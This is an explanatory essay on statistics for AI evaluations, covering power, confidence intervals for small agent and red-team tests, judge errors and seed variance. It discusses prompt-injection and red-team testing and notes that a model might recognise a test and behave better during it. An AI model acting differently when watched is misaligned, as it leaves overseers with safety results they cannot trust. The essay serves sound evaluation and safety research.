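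The 12 teams were the groups in this design, so an ordinary power formula applied to 1,772 markets would have greatly overstated the power. Galanis instead simulated experiments with the same design, adding an effect of known size and generating new outcomes that varied randomly both between and within teams. He then ran the planned test, with its correction for the small number of teams, and repeated the process 1,000 times for each effect size. When he added no effect, 4% to 7% of the tests were significant, so the correction kept false positives near the intended 5%.

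He measured accuracy by the log error, which is minus the natural logarithm of the final price of the correct answer. The error is 0 when that price is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and can exceed 30 when it is extremely close to 0. The typical market did well, with a median error of 0.09, but a minority with very large errors raised the mean to 5.2.

For comments, the minimum detectable effect on the mean was about 0.8, or 7% of a standard deviation. The estimated effect was −0.19 with a standard error of 0.32, so the confidence interval excludes effects much larger than 0.8 in either direction. This supports Galanis's description of the null result as informative.

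How informative the null result was for the prompt to plan ahead depended on how hard the markets were. In the hardest markets, the median error was 0.69 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.36. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement that moved the typical price of the correct answer from 0.50 to about 0.72, but it could have missed a smaller one. In the second-hardest markets, the median error was 0.28 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.38, so the experiment would probably have missed the improvement even if the prompt had eliminated the error in the typical market. Galanis therefore calls the first null result informative and the second uninformative.

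The easy markets had a different problem. The typical easy market was already almost perfectly accurate, so no treatment could have improved it. A null result was therefore guaranteed, even though the minimum detectable effects on the median were 0.04 or less, which would normally suggest excellent power. The same thing happens when researchers test a safeguard on prompts that the unprotected model already refuses.

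Galanis could not identify a minimum detectable effect of the starting price on the mean, because the test did not reach 80% power even for the largest effects he simulated. He describes this as the weakest of his null results.

Galanis's reading of trading time is harder to accept. He reports a minimum detectable effect of about 2.0 on the mean and concludes that the null result is informative. But the estimated effect of trading for six rounds instead of three was −1.8, with a standard error of 1.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.1 to +0.5, and correcting for having only 12 teams would widen it. The data are therefore compatible with a reduction in error about twice the minimum detectable effect. When Galanis repeated the analysis without clustering, the six-round effect became significant. He reasonably takes this as a sign that the estimate is sensitive to the assumed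 correlations, but such a sensitive estimate is not good evidence that six rounds make no difference. As in Greenland's drug trial, high power before the experiment does not make a null result informative when the confidence interval includes large effects.

Galanis considered using more than 40 teams to address the small number of groups. He decided against it because it would have required running more than 12,000 markets and including weaker models, whose failures readers could dismiss as unrepresentative. Running more markets with the same 12 teams would have been simpler, but would have done little to show whether the results hold for other teams.

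## Safety tests with a few dozen or a few hundred tasks

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, but most tests of AI agents are far smaller. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, has only 89 tasks. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, reading files, running commands and changing course when something fails. A task can take dozens of steps, and each needs at least one call to the model, so large tests are expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports the cost of running three frontier models once through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-engineering tasks. Two of the models cost more than $1,000 each, and one of those cost more than $2,200. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 for running one agent on eight benchmarks.

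Other tests are small because experts have to write them or label the answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give several examples. CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts, took an estimated $2 million of work by law students and attorneys. More than 60 mathematicians collaborated on FrontierMath, which had around 300 problems.

Small tests have low power, as the earlier formulas show. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the formulas themselves also become unreliable in small tests. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, depends on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in their title), under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution. With few tasks this interval is usually too narrow, just as clustered intervals are with few groups.

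### Passing 28 of 30 tasks

Suppose an agent visits 30 web pages that contain hidden malicious instructions and ignores them on 28 pages. Its pass rate is 93.3%, with a standard error of √(0.933 × 0.067/30), or 4.6 percentage points. The normal interval runs from 84.4% to 102.3%. The upper end is impossible, but the lower end is more misleading because people will believe it. A developer who requires a true pass rate of at least 80% would think the agent had comfortably met the requirement.

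That conclusion is wrong because the standard error was calculated from the observed pass rate, and a score that is high by luck makes the standard error too small. If the true rate were 80%, the standard error would be 7.3 points. A score of 93.3% would then be only 1.8 standard errors above 80%, which is not enough to reject 80% at the 5% level.

The Wilson interval makes this check for every possible true rate, using the standard error that each rate implies, and keeps the rates that pass. With *p̂* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96, its ends are

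[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

A simple Bayesian method gives almost the same interval. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *s* passes and *f* failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), here Beta(29, 3), and the interval is its middle 95%. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees that at least 95% of intervals built this way contain the true rate, but they are usually wider than necessary.

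| Method | 95% interval after 28 passes in 30 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 84.4% to 102.3% |
| Wilson | 78.7% to 98.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 78.6% to 98.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 77.9% to 99.2% |

All three alternatives include 80%, so the developer needs more tasks.

The normal interval is least accurate when the true pass rate is near 0% or 100%, as it should be with a good safeguard. If the true rate is 95%, about 21% of 30-task tests will contain no failures, and their normal intervals will shrink to the single point 100% (the next section covers what such a result shows). Across all 30-task tests, the normal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time, compared with about 94% for the Wilson interval.

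### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true pass rates. They drew 100 pass rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This made 80,000 datasets, and they repeated the process five times. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

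With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval had 92.5% coverage, meaning that it missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. That is bad but not disastrous. Coverage is much worse in smaller tests. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives average coverage of about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3.

Bootstrap intervals also had poor coverage. Researchers make them by repeatedly resampling their data and measuring how much the average varies. If the agent passed every task, every resample also contains only passes, so the average doesn't vary. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their intended coverage at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for a single model's pass rate.

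The simulation favored the Bayesian interval because it drew its true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried cases where the two distributions differed, such as models that mostly do well or mostly do badly. The Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal intervals, especially on small tests.

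### When simple standard errors are good enough

Miller's formulas still work for the large benchmarks he had in mind, and Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for tests with thousands of questions. If a model passes 933 of 1,000 tasks, the normal interval is 91.8% to 94.8% and the Wilson interval is 91.6% to 94.7%, a difference too small to base a decision on. Standard errors also work for scores that are not simply right or wrong, and readers can combine them across papers using only summary figures.

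Bowyer and colleagues reply that better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests, so researchers don't need to decide whether a test is large enough, and they deliberately give no cutoff. Their argument seems clearly right for a single pass rate, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code.

Even with many tasks, the normal interval can be unreliable when failures are rare. If an agent fails 2 of 1,000 tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.48% with the normal interval and 0.73% with the Wilson interval. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of agents that pass tasks without properly solving them, uses Wilson intervals because many of its observed rates are close to zero.

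The choice of method is less clear for comparisons between two models on the same tasks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the paired results because the non-Bayesian methods they tried had poor coverage on small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, disagrees. In new simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian model, produced fewer false positives and ran much faster. The formula adds one imaginary task that only the first model passes and one that only the second passes, then applies the usual normal formula to the paired differences. Arawjo also found that no bootstrap interval reached its intended coverage on paired pass-or-fail data, even with 100 items.

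Small tests are harder to analyze when their tasks come in related groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors were too small on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every test size. Switching to a Wilson interval wouldn't fix the analysis of 30 tasks in five groups, because it assumes that all 30 tasks are independent.

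### Counting only the disagreements

McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which two systems disagree, has an exact version that needs no normal approximation. If neither system is better, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example of two methods tested on 20 tasks. Both succeed on 7 tasks and both fail on 4. On the other 9, where their results differ, the new method succeeds on 8 and fails on 1. The probability that nine fair coin tosses split 8 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or about 0.039. The result is significant even though the test uses only 9 of the 20 tasks.

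A test cannot give a significant result if the two systems disagree on very few tasks. If they disagree on five tasks and all five favour the same system, the exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six disagreements, and six are enough only if they all favour the same system.

Small tests often produce few disagreements between two systems. If the systems disagree on 20% of tasks, a 30-task test yields six disagreements on average. Even if one system won every disagreement, which would be a true difference of 20 percentage points, the exact test would be significant only about 57% of the time.

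For larger tests, researchers can approximate the minimum detectable effect from the share of tasks on which the systems disagree, *d*:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this formula to two methods of choosing which video frames to show a model. The two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so the minimum detectable effect was 8.3 points. Other comparisons on the same questions had disagreement rates of 2.5% to 7.5%, so their minimum detectable effects were between 3 and 5 points. If two systems disagree on 20% of tasks, the formula gives the following minimum detectable effects.

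| Tasks | Expected disagreements | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 18 | 13 points |
| 200 | 40 | 9 points |
| 500 | 100 | 6 points |

The exact test also produces more null results than it should. Because the number of disagreements is a whole number, the test usually can't have a false positive rate of exactly 5%, so its actual rate is lower. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated how the test performs in 9,595 scenarios. With 10 to 30 pairs, its false positive rate averaged under 1%.

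They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in any of their scenarios. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the mid-p version needed 43 pairs on average, against 49 for the exact test. In one of their medical examples, 8 of 21 children changed status after a transplant, 7 in one direction and 1 in the other. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039, so the result is significant only with the mid-p version. Arawjo also recommends mid-p for small AI evaluations.

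### The null controls in *Outcome Monitors*

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested a monitor that warns agents when a tool returns data that looks normal but cannot be right, such as a negative price. The monitor adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. On tasks with planted faults, four models completed 10.9% without the notes and 28.1% with them, a highly significant improvement.

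The follow-up experiments produced several null results. In one, the agent attempted 32 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and completed 25 with the notes and 25 without them. The outcome differed on only four tasks, two in each direction, which gives a p-value of 1. With so few differences, no result could have reached significance at the 0.05 level, because even a 4-to-0 split would have given a p-value of 0.125, or 0.0625 with the mid-p version. The Bonett–Price interval for the effect of the notes runs from 14 points worse to 14 points better, so this experiment gives little reason to think that the notes don't work on AppWorld.

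Five other controls, each with 114 pairs (57 tasks attempted by two models), tested which features of the notes mattered and whether the monitor did harm when nothing was wrong. A sixth used 50 pairs from τ-bench, a simulated shop, with a fault that made order totals inconsistent. Panthi and Abdelfattah estimated by simulation that the minimum detectable effect was 17 to 19 points with 114 pairs and 23 points with 50. They concluded that the null results could not establish equivalence.

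The last column here is calculated from the width of each published interval. It is 2.8 times the standard error that the interval implies.

| Comparison | Observed difference | 95% interval | Stated minimum detectable effect | Minimum detectable effect implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning against a generic one | −2.6 points | −11.4 to +6.1 | 18 points | 12.5 points |
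| Always checking results against a second tool | +2.6 points | −2.6 to +7.9 | 19 points | 7.5 points |
| Monitor on tasks with no faults | 0 points | −5.3 to +5.3 | 17 points | 7.5 points |
| Warning on time against slightly late | +0.9 points | −4.4 to +6.1 | 18 points | 7.5 points |
| Warning without the list of tools against no warning | +0.9 points | −6.1 to +7.9 | 18 points | 10 points |
| Monitor on inconsistent order totals | 0 points | −16 to +16 | 23 points | 23 points |

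For the five larger controls, the stated minimum detectable effects are far too high, probably because the simulations took little or no account of pairing. Panthi and Abdelfattah don't state how often they assumed paired outcomes would agree, but the formula for two separate samples of 114 tasks gives 16 to 18 points, close to what they report. The actual paired outcomes agreed much more often than unrelated outcomes would. On the tasks with no faults, agents completed 65% in each condition, so about 52 of the 114 pairs would have disagreed if the outcomes had been unrelated. Only 10 did, and using that number in the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 8 points.

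One of the paper's significant results also suggests that the minimum detectable effect was below 18 points. Restoring the list of tools to the warning raised completion by 11.4 points (p = 0.028) in a comparison that also used 114 pairs. If the minimum detectable effect had been 18 points, the standard error would have been about 6.4 points, and a difference would have needed to exceed 12.6 points to be significant.

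Pairs agreed less often in the τ-bench control. Of the 50 pairs, 18 disagreed, nine in each direction, which is close to the 21 expected if the two outcomes in a pair were unrelated. Pairing therefore helped very little, and the stated figure was about right. This null result is the least informative of the six, since the monitor could have raised or lowered completion by 15 points.

Someone deciding whether to install the monitor would want to know whether it disrupts normal work. The interval rules out a 10-point drop in completion, even though the experiment's stated minimum detectable effect is 17 points. A minimum detectable effect calculated in advance depends on a guess about how noisy the results will be, whereas the interval is calculated from the noise in the actual results. The interval can also show different limits for benefit and harm, which a single minimum detectable effect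 cannot. For the policy of always checking results, it allows a benefit of nearly 8 points but a harm of less than 3. The interval is more reassuring than the minimum detectable effect here, although it was less reassuring in Galanis's comparison of trading times.

These intervals come from a bootstrap, and Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow for this kind of data. The Bonett–Price formula widens the interval for fault-free tasks from ±5.3 points to ±5.9, although it ignores that both models attempted the same tasks. The wider interval still excludes a 10-point drop. Panthi and Abdelfattah were nevertheless right not to claim equivalence, because they had not declared in advance how small a difference would count as negligible.

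A narrow interval can also mean that the two conditions hardly differed in practice. The policy of always checking results led to only 19 checks across 114 attempts, so its null result is weak evidence about whether checking helps when agents do it. Similarly, the monitor gave false warnings in only 14 of the 114 attempts on fault-free tasks. The experiment is decent evidence that installing the monitor does little harm overall when false warnings are this rare, but much weaker evidence that a false warning is harmless. A monitor that gave false warnings more often would need a new test.

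## A red-team test in which no harmful output appears

A red-team test is a deliberate attempt to get harmful output from a model. Suppose researchers send a model 520 harmful requests, the number in the widely used public set AdvBench, and every answer is harmless. The normal interval is useless here because it shrinks to a single point, but 520 harmless answers still limit how high the harm rate can plausibly be.

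### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of such requests that get a harmful answer. The probability that *n* independent requests all get harmless answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability reaches 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

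*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 520 requests the bound is 3/520, or about 0.58%. The exact calculation gives 0.57%, or 1 in 174. At any higher harm rate, a test of 520 requests would produce at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk per operation ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

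A harm rate of 0.57% would mean 5,700 harmful answers per million such requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

The bound is a worst case, so it is poorly suited to comparing two systems. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use it this way may end up comparing a bound with an estimate. Suppose an old safeguard let through 2 harmful answers in 2,000, an observed rate of 0.1%. A new one that let through none in 520 has an upper bound of 0.57%, and it looks worse only because its upper bound is being compared with the old one's observed rate.

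The rule of three also leaves out what researchers knew before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, think this discards too much information. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has one. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper limit is 0.11%.

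Most of that reassurance comes from the prior. The chosen prior already implies about a two-in-three chance that the risk is below one in a million, and 167 patients are far too few to show that. Even priors meant to be neutral give different upper limits when there are no events. For 520 harmless answers, the upper limit is 0.57% with a uniform prior and 0.37% with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice. A developer who quotes an upper limit below the one from the rule of three should publish the prior behind it.

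### How far a clean result moves belief

Kaur, who works in the research group of the security company APIsec, uses the same probabilities to calculate an evidence ratio. Let *p*_u be a harm rate that would be unacceptable and *p*_s one that would be acceptable. The probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*_u)ⁿ at the first rate and (1 − *p*_s)ⁿ at the second, so the ratio is

[(1 − *p*_u)/(1 − *p*_s)]ⁿ

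Suppose the rate of harmful output is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts produces no harmful output 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one. The evidence ratio (the first probability divided by the second) is 0.77, so a reader who started at even odds should still think there is a 44% chance that the higher rate is correct.

The same test is much more informative when the two rates are 1% and 0.5%. Each harmless answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. Kaur calculates that harmless answers to 458 independent prompts in a row reduce those odds tenfold.

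| Harm rates compared | Twofold | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far a test should reduce the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a regulator who starts at even odds needs a hundredfold reduction before approving it. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, which is feasible, but about 92,000 at 0.01%.

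Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical limit for a test. At that size, a test with no harmful output cannot halve the odds of any harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, so Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that rare. The limit is a judgment about cost, so it would rise if testing became cheaper.

### A clean result against a single failure

Now suppose that one of the 520 answers is harmful. The 519 harmless answers still count towards the lower rate, but the harmful one multiplies the odds of the higher rate by *p*_u/*p*_s, which is 2 in all these comparisons. The evidence ratio becomes

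(*p*_u/*p*_s) × [(1 − *p*_u)/(1 − *p*_s)]ⁿ⁻¹

A ratio below 1 favours the lower harm rate, and a ratio above 1 favours the higher.

| Harm rates compared | Ratio with no failures in 520 | Ratio with one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Kaur measures the strength of a result by how far its ratio is from 1 in either direction. On that measure, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the higher rate is below about 0.13%, and weaker evidence above that rate.

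This does not mean that a clean result can cancel out a failure. When the higher rate is above about 0.27%, both results favour the lower rate. Researchers would expect about five failures in 520 at 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either rate. The clean result outweighs an opposing failure only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. At every rate in the table, finding one failure instead of none doubles the odds of the higher rate.

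These ratios concern how often a model fails. Sometimes researchers need to know whether it can produce a particular output at all, for example when a single instance could be catastrophic. One failure that others can reproduce nearly proves that it can, and 520 harmless answers provide almost no evidence either way.

### Testing whether a safeguard lowers a small harm rate

It takes far more prompts to show that a safeguard lowers a harm rate than to put a bound on the rate. For 80% power in a two-sided 5% test with separate prompts, each arm needs

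*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the baseline rate and *p*₂ is the rate with the safeguard. Detecting a cut from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 independent prompts per arm. Kaur gives 3,679 for a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. To detect a cut from 0.1% to 0.05%, researchers need about 47,000 per arm.

In both two-sided designs, the baseline arm should produce about 47 harmful answers and the safeguard arm about 23. The experiment with 200 prompts per arm and a cut in the harmful-answer rate from 20% to 10% would produce 40 and 20. The power to detect a halving depends mostly on the number of harmful answers, so rarer harms need more prompts to produce the same number.

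In Kaur's simulations, even a one-sided test had only about 23% power to detect a halving of a 1% baseline harm rate with 520 prompts per arm. A null result then has an evidence ratio of 0.81. So 520 prompts can provide good evidence that one model's harm rate is nearer 0.5% than 1%, but 520 per arm provide very little evidence about whether a safeguard has halved the rate.

### When the baseline is already near zero

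If the model without the safeguard gives no harmful answers, the model with the safeguard can at best match it. When the two arms are the same size and the safeguard arm has no harmful answers, the baseline arm needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, the same minimum as in McNemar's exact test.

If the baseline harm rate is 1%, a test with 520 prompts per arm has about a 42% chance of finding a significant benefit from a safeguard that prevents every harmful answer. The chance falls to about 5% at a baseline rate of 0.5%, and to about 0.002% at 0.1%. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a null result provides practically no evidence about whether the safeguard works.

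Commercial models have been moving into this range. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 97.27% of requests that violated the company's policies, and Opus 4.1 to 98.76%, with margins of 0.43 and 0.29 percentage points. The rate of harmful answers fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, and the test was large enough to detect the drop. If the margins are for 95% confidence intervals, they correspond to about 5,500 independent answers per model.

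The rate of harmless answers had reached 99.78% by Opus 4.5, and *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the test saturated. A test would need about 21,000 independent prompts per arm to detect a halving of the remaining 0.22%. With 5,500, the power would be only about 30%. In 2026, Anthropic again reported high rates of harmless answers to single harmful requests, this time for Claude Opus 5.

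One remedy is to use prompts on which the unprotected model fails more often. Anthropic has run experimental, higher-difficulty versions of its harmful-request test. If the unprotected model fails on 20% of the harder prompts, 200 prompts per arm are enough to detect a halving of that rate. The result shows how well the safeguard works on those prompts, but researchers can't assume that the safeguard would also halve the harm rate in ordinary use.

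Researchers can also record more than whether each answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that a query will produce the harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if the one sampled answer was harmless. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, transform each to −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the results against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points lie close to a straight line, which they extend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

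When 900 queries were used to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a test a hundredth of the size, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because a computer can calculate that directly, but a real harmful answer could take many forms.

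Using a very large number of questions can also work when a computer can write and score them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates on school mathematics problems with an evaluation size of one million. It used importance sampling, which draws the questions most likely to cause failures more often and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. On one type of problem, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%, a difference that a test of a few hundred questions would almost certainly miss. Scoring is much harder when it requires judging whether an answer is harmful.

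### Mistakes by the scorer

Researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide which answers are harmful. If the judge misses 30% of harmful answers, finding none in 520 prompts only shows that the rate of *detected* harm is below 0.57%. The bound on the true rate is 0.57%/0.7, or about 0.8%.

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag about five in 520, so even a perfectly safe model would rarely finish the test with no flagged answers. In a comparison, these false alarms raise the measured rate of harmful answers in both arms by about one percentage point. Detecting a cut in the true rate from 1% to 0.5% then takes about 11,000 prompts per arm instead of about 4,700.

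Judges do make mistakes on this scale. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran two popular judges on more than five million answers. The two judges' rates of harmful output differed by up to 24%, depending on which model wrote the answers, so swapping the judge could change which of two models looks safer.

They suggest checking about 100 of a judge's decisions by hand. This would expose a bad judge, but the rule of three applies to this check too. If all 100 decisions are correct, the judge's error rate could still be 3%, several times the harm rate the test is supposed to rule out. A random sample of 100 answers will also contain hardly any harmful ones, so it shows almost nothing about how many the judge misses. To measure that, the sample has to include many answers already known to be harmful.

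*Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a check of the judge's accuracy into the significance test. Researchers estimate the judge's hit rate and false alarm rate on a small human-labelled set, then use both to correct the results on a much larger set scored only by the judge. If the judge is good enough, this gives more power than the human labels alone.

### Whether the prompts resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that prompts are independent, but Beyer and colleagues describe AdvBench's prompts as highly repetitive. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, a statistical model that accounts for the grouping would raise the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.2%.

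When a model answers each prompt several times, failures can be counted per prompt or per answer. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers could have been harmful. The share of prompts with a failure was 1.2%, but the share of harmful answers, which is more relevant to users, could have been as low as 0.24%.

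Repeating the same prompt can also reveal failures that a single answer misses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates started near zero and settled at a higher level only after a moderate number of answers.

Even an error-free count of harmful outputs covers only the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most people don't ask chatbots for anything harmful, so this difference is unsurprising, and it doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match what malicious users send. Kaur found no large public collection of real malicious prompts to compare them with. The 0.57% bound therefore can't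 be applied to ordinary or malicious users without further reason to think the test prompts represent what they send. The inference would be weaker still if the model recognised the test and behaved better during it.

Skilled testers who adapt to a model's answers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts, if they know how often their approach works. In Kaur's invented example, a team would find harm 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If the team finds nothing, the evidence ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. About 4,400 clean prompts would give the same ratio if the two models' rates of harmful output were 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the team would find harm 85% of the time in the acceptable model, the ratio is only 0.67. The campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

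To estimate the 90% figure, testers can try the same approach on a model they know to be unsafe. Developers often have such a model, but Kaur says that almost none publish the success rate.

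## A fine-tuning method tested with three training runs

The tests so far compared models that already existed. A developer choosing between two finished models only needs to know how those two behave, and a test with enough questions will show that. But researchers who report that a training method produces safer models are claiming that it would also do so for other people, who would have to train their own models. Training involves chance, so the same method can produce a good model in one run and a worse one in the next. Testing a single model can't show how much of its score comes from the method and how much from chance in training, no matter how many questions the test contains.

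In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe learning late in a project that a single training run was not enough to establish their method's effect. They fine-tuned several open models, training them further on new data, to reason in Greek. One of their released models answers 73.7% of 5,156 Greek questions correctly, against 80.6% for the model they started from. With so many questions, the standard error of the difference is under 1 point, which is solid evidence that these two models differ. But they decline to call the 6.9-point loss an effect of their method, because they had trained that model only once.

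### One configuration, three scores

To measure how much chance in training affects the results, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times with the same data, settings and number of steps. They changed only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The seed determined the starting values of the weights they added to the model and the order of the training examples. They then gave all three models the same Greek test at temperature zero.

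| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation of the three averages is 4.4 points. A test with 1,000 questions, like the one used for most of the project, has a margin of about ±3.4 points from the choice of questions. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so random variation between training runs contributed roughly two and a half times as much error as the choice of questions. A paper that reports one run with an error bar based only on the questions leaves out the larger source of error.

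Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. That interval is valid only if the scores are normally distributed, and these three don't look normal. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the method may fail in about one run in three, scoring 8 points low. One failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from 1% to 91%. If the true rate is one in three, there was a 30% chance that all three runs would succeed. If they had, the scores might have differed by only a few tenths of a point, and the method would have looked extremely reliable.

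### Which conclusions the repeated runs overturned

The fine-tuned models had not beaten the original on accuracy, and for several weeks Kirouane and Petrocheilos treated this as a problem with their data. They built five more training sets and compared datasets, ways of selecting examples and training schedules, usually with one run each. Every difference they had interpreted turned out to be smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst of their identical runs. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

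They also withdrew several findings for reasons unrelated to seeds. For example, all 12 of the fine-tuned models they checked scored 3 points lower than the original on commonsense questions. Bad luck in training could not plausibly explain 12 results in the same direction. But when they asked the same questions and requested only the letter of the answer, the 3-point loss became a 1.7-point gain. The models had lost marks because of how they wrote out their answers. Repeated training does not protect against this kind of error, because every new run is scored in the same faulty way.

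One accuracy effect was statistically significant. The training data had two halves, one with worked reasoning and one without. Six runs used only the reasoning half and averaged 73.6. Nine runs trained on the reasoning half first and then on a mixture of both, and averaged 66.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested the 6.9-point difference with a permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large. There are 5,005 ways to pick 6 runs out of 15, and the p-value of 0.0008 means that only about four of them produce such a difference.

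This is much better evidence than any single pair of runs, though the 15 runs came from the project's history, not a planned experiment. The training data changed between versions, and the versions are unevenly split between the two groups. Shuffling labels only among runs that shared a version allowed just 16 arrangements and raised the p-value to 0.125. That test could not have reached significance, because its lowest possible p-value was 0.0625.

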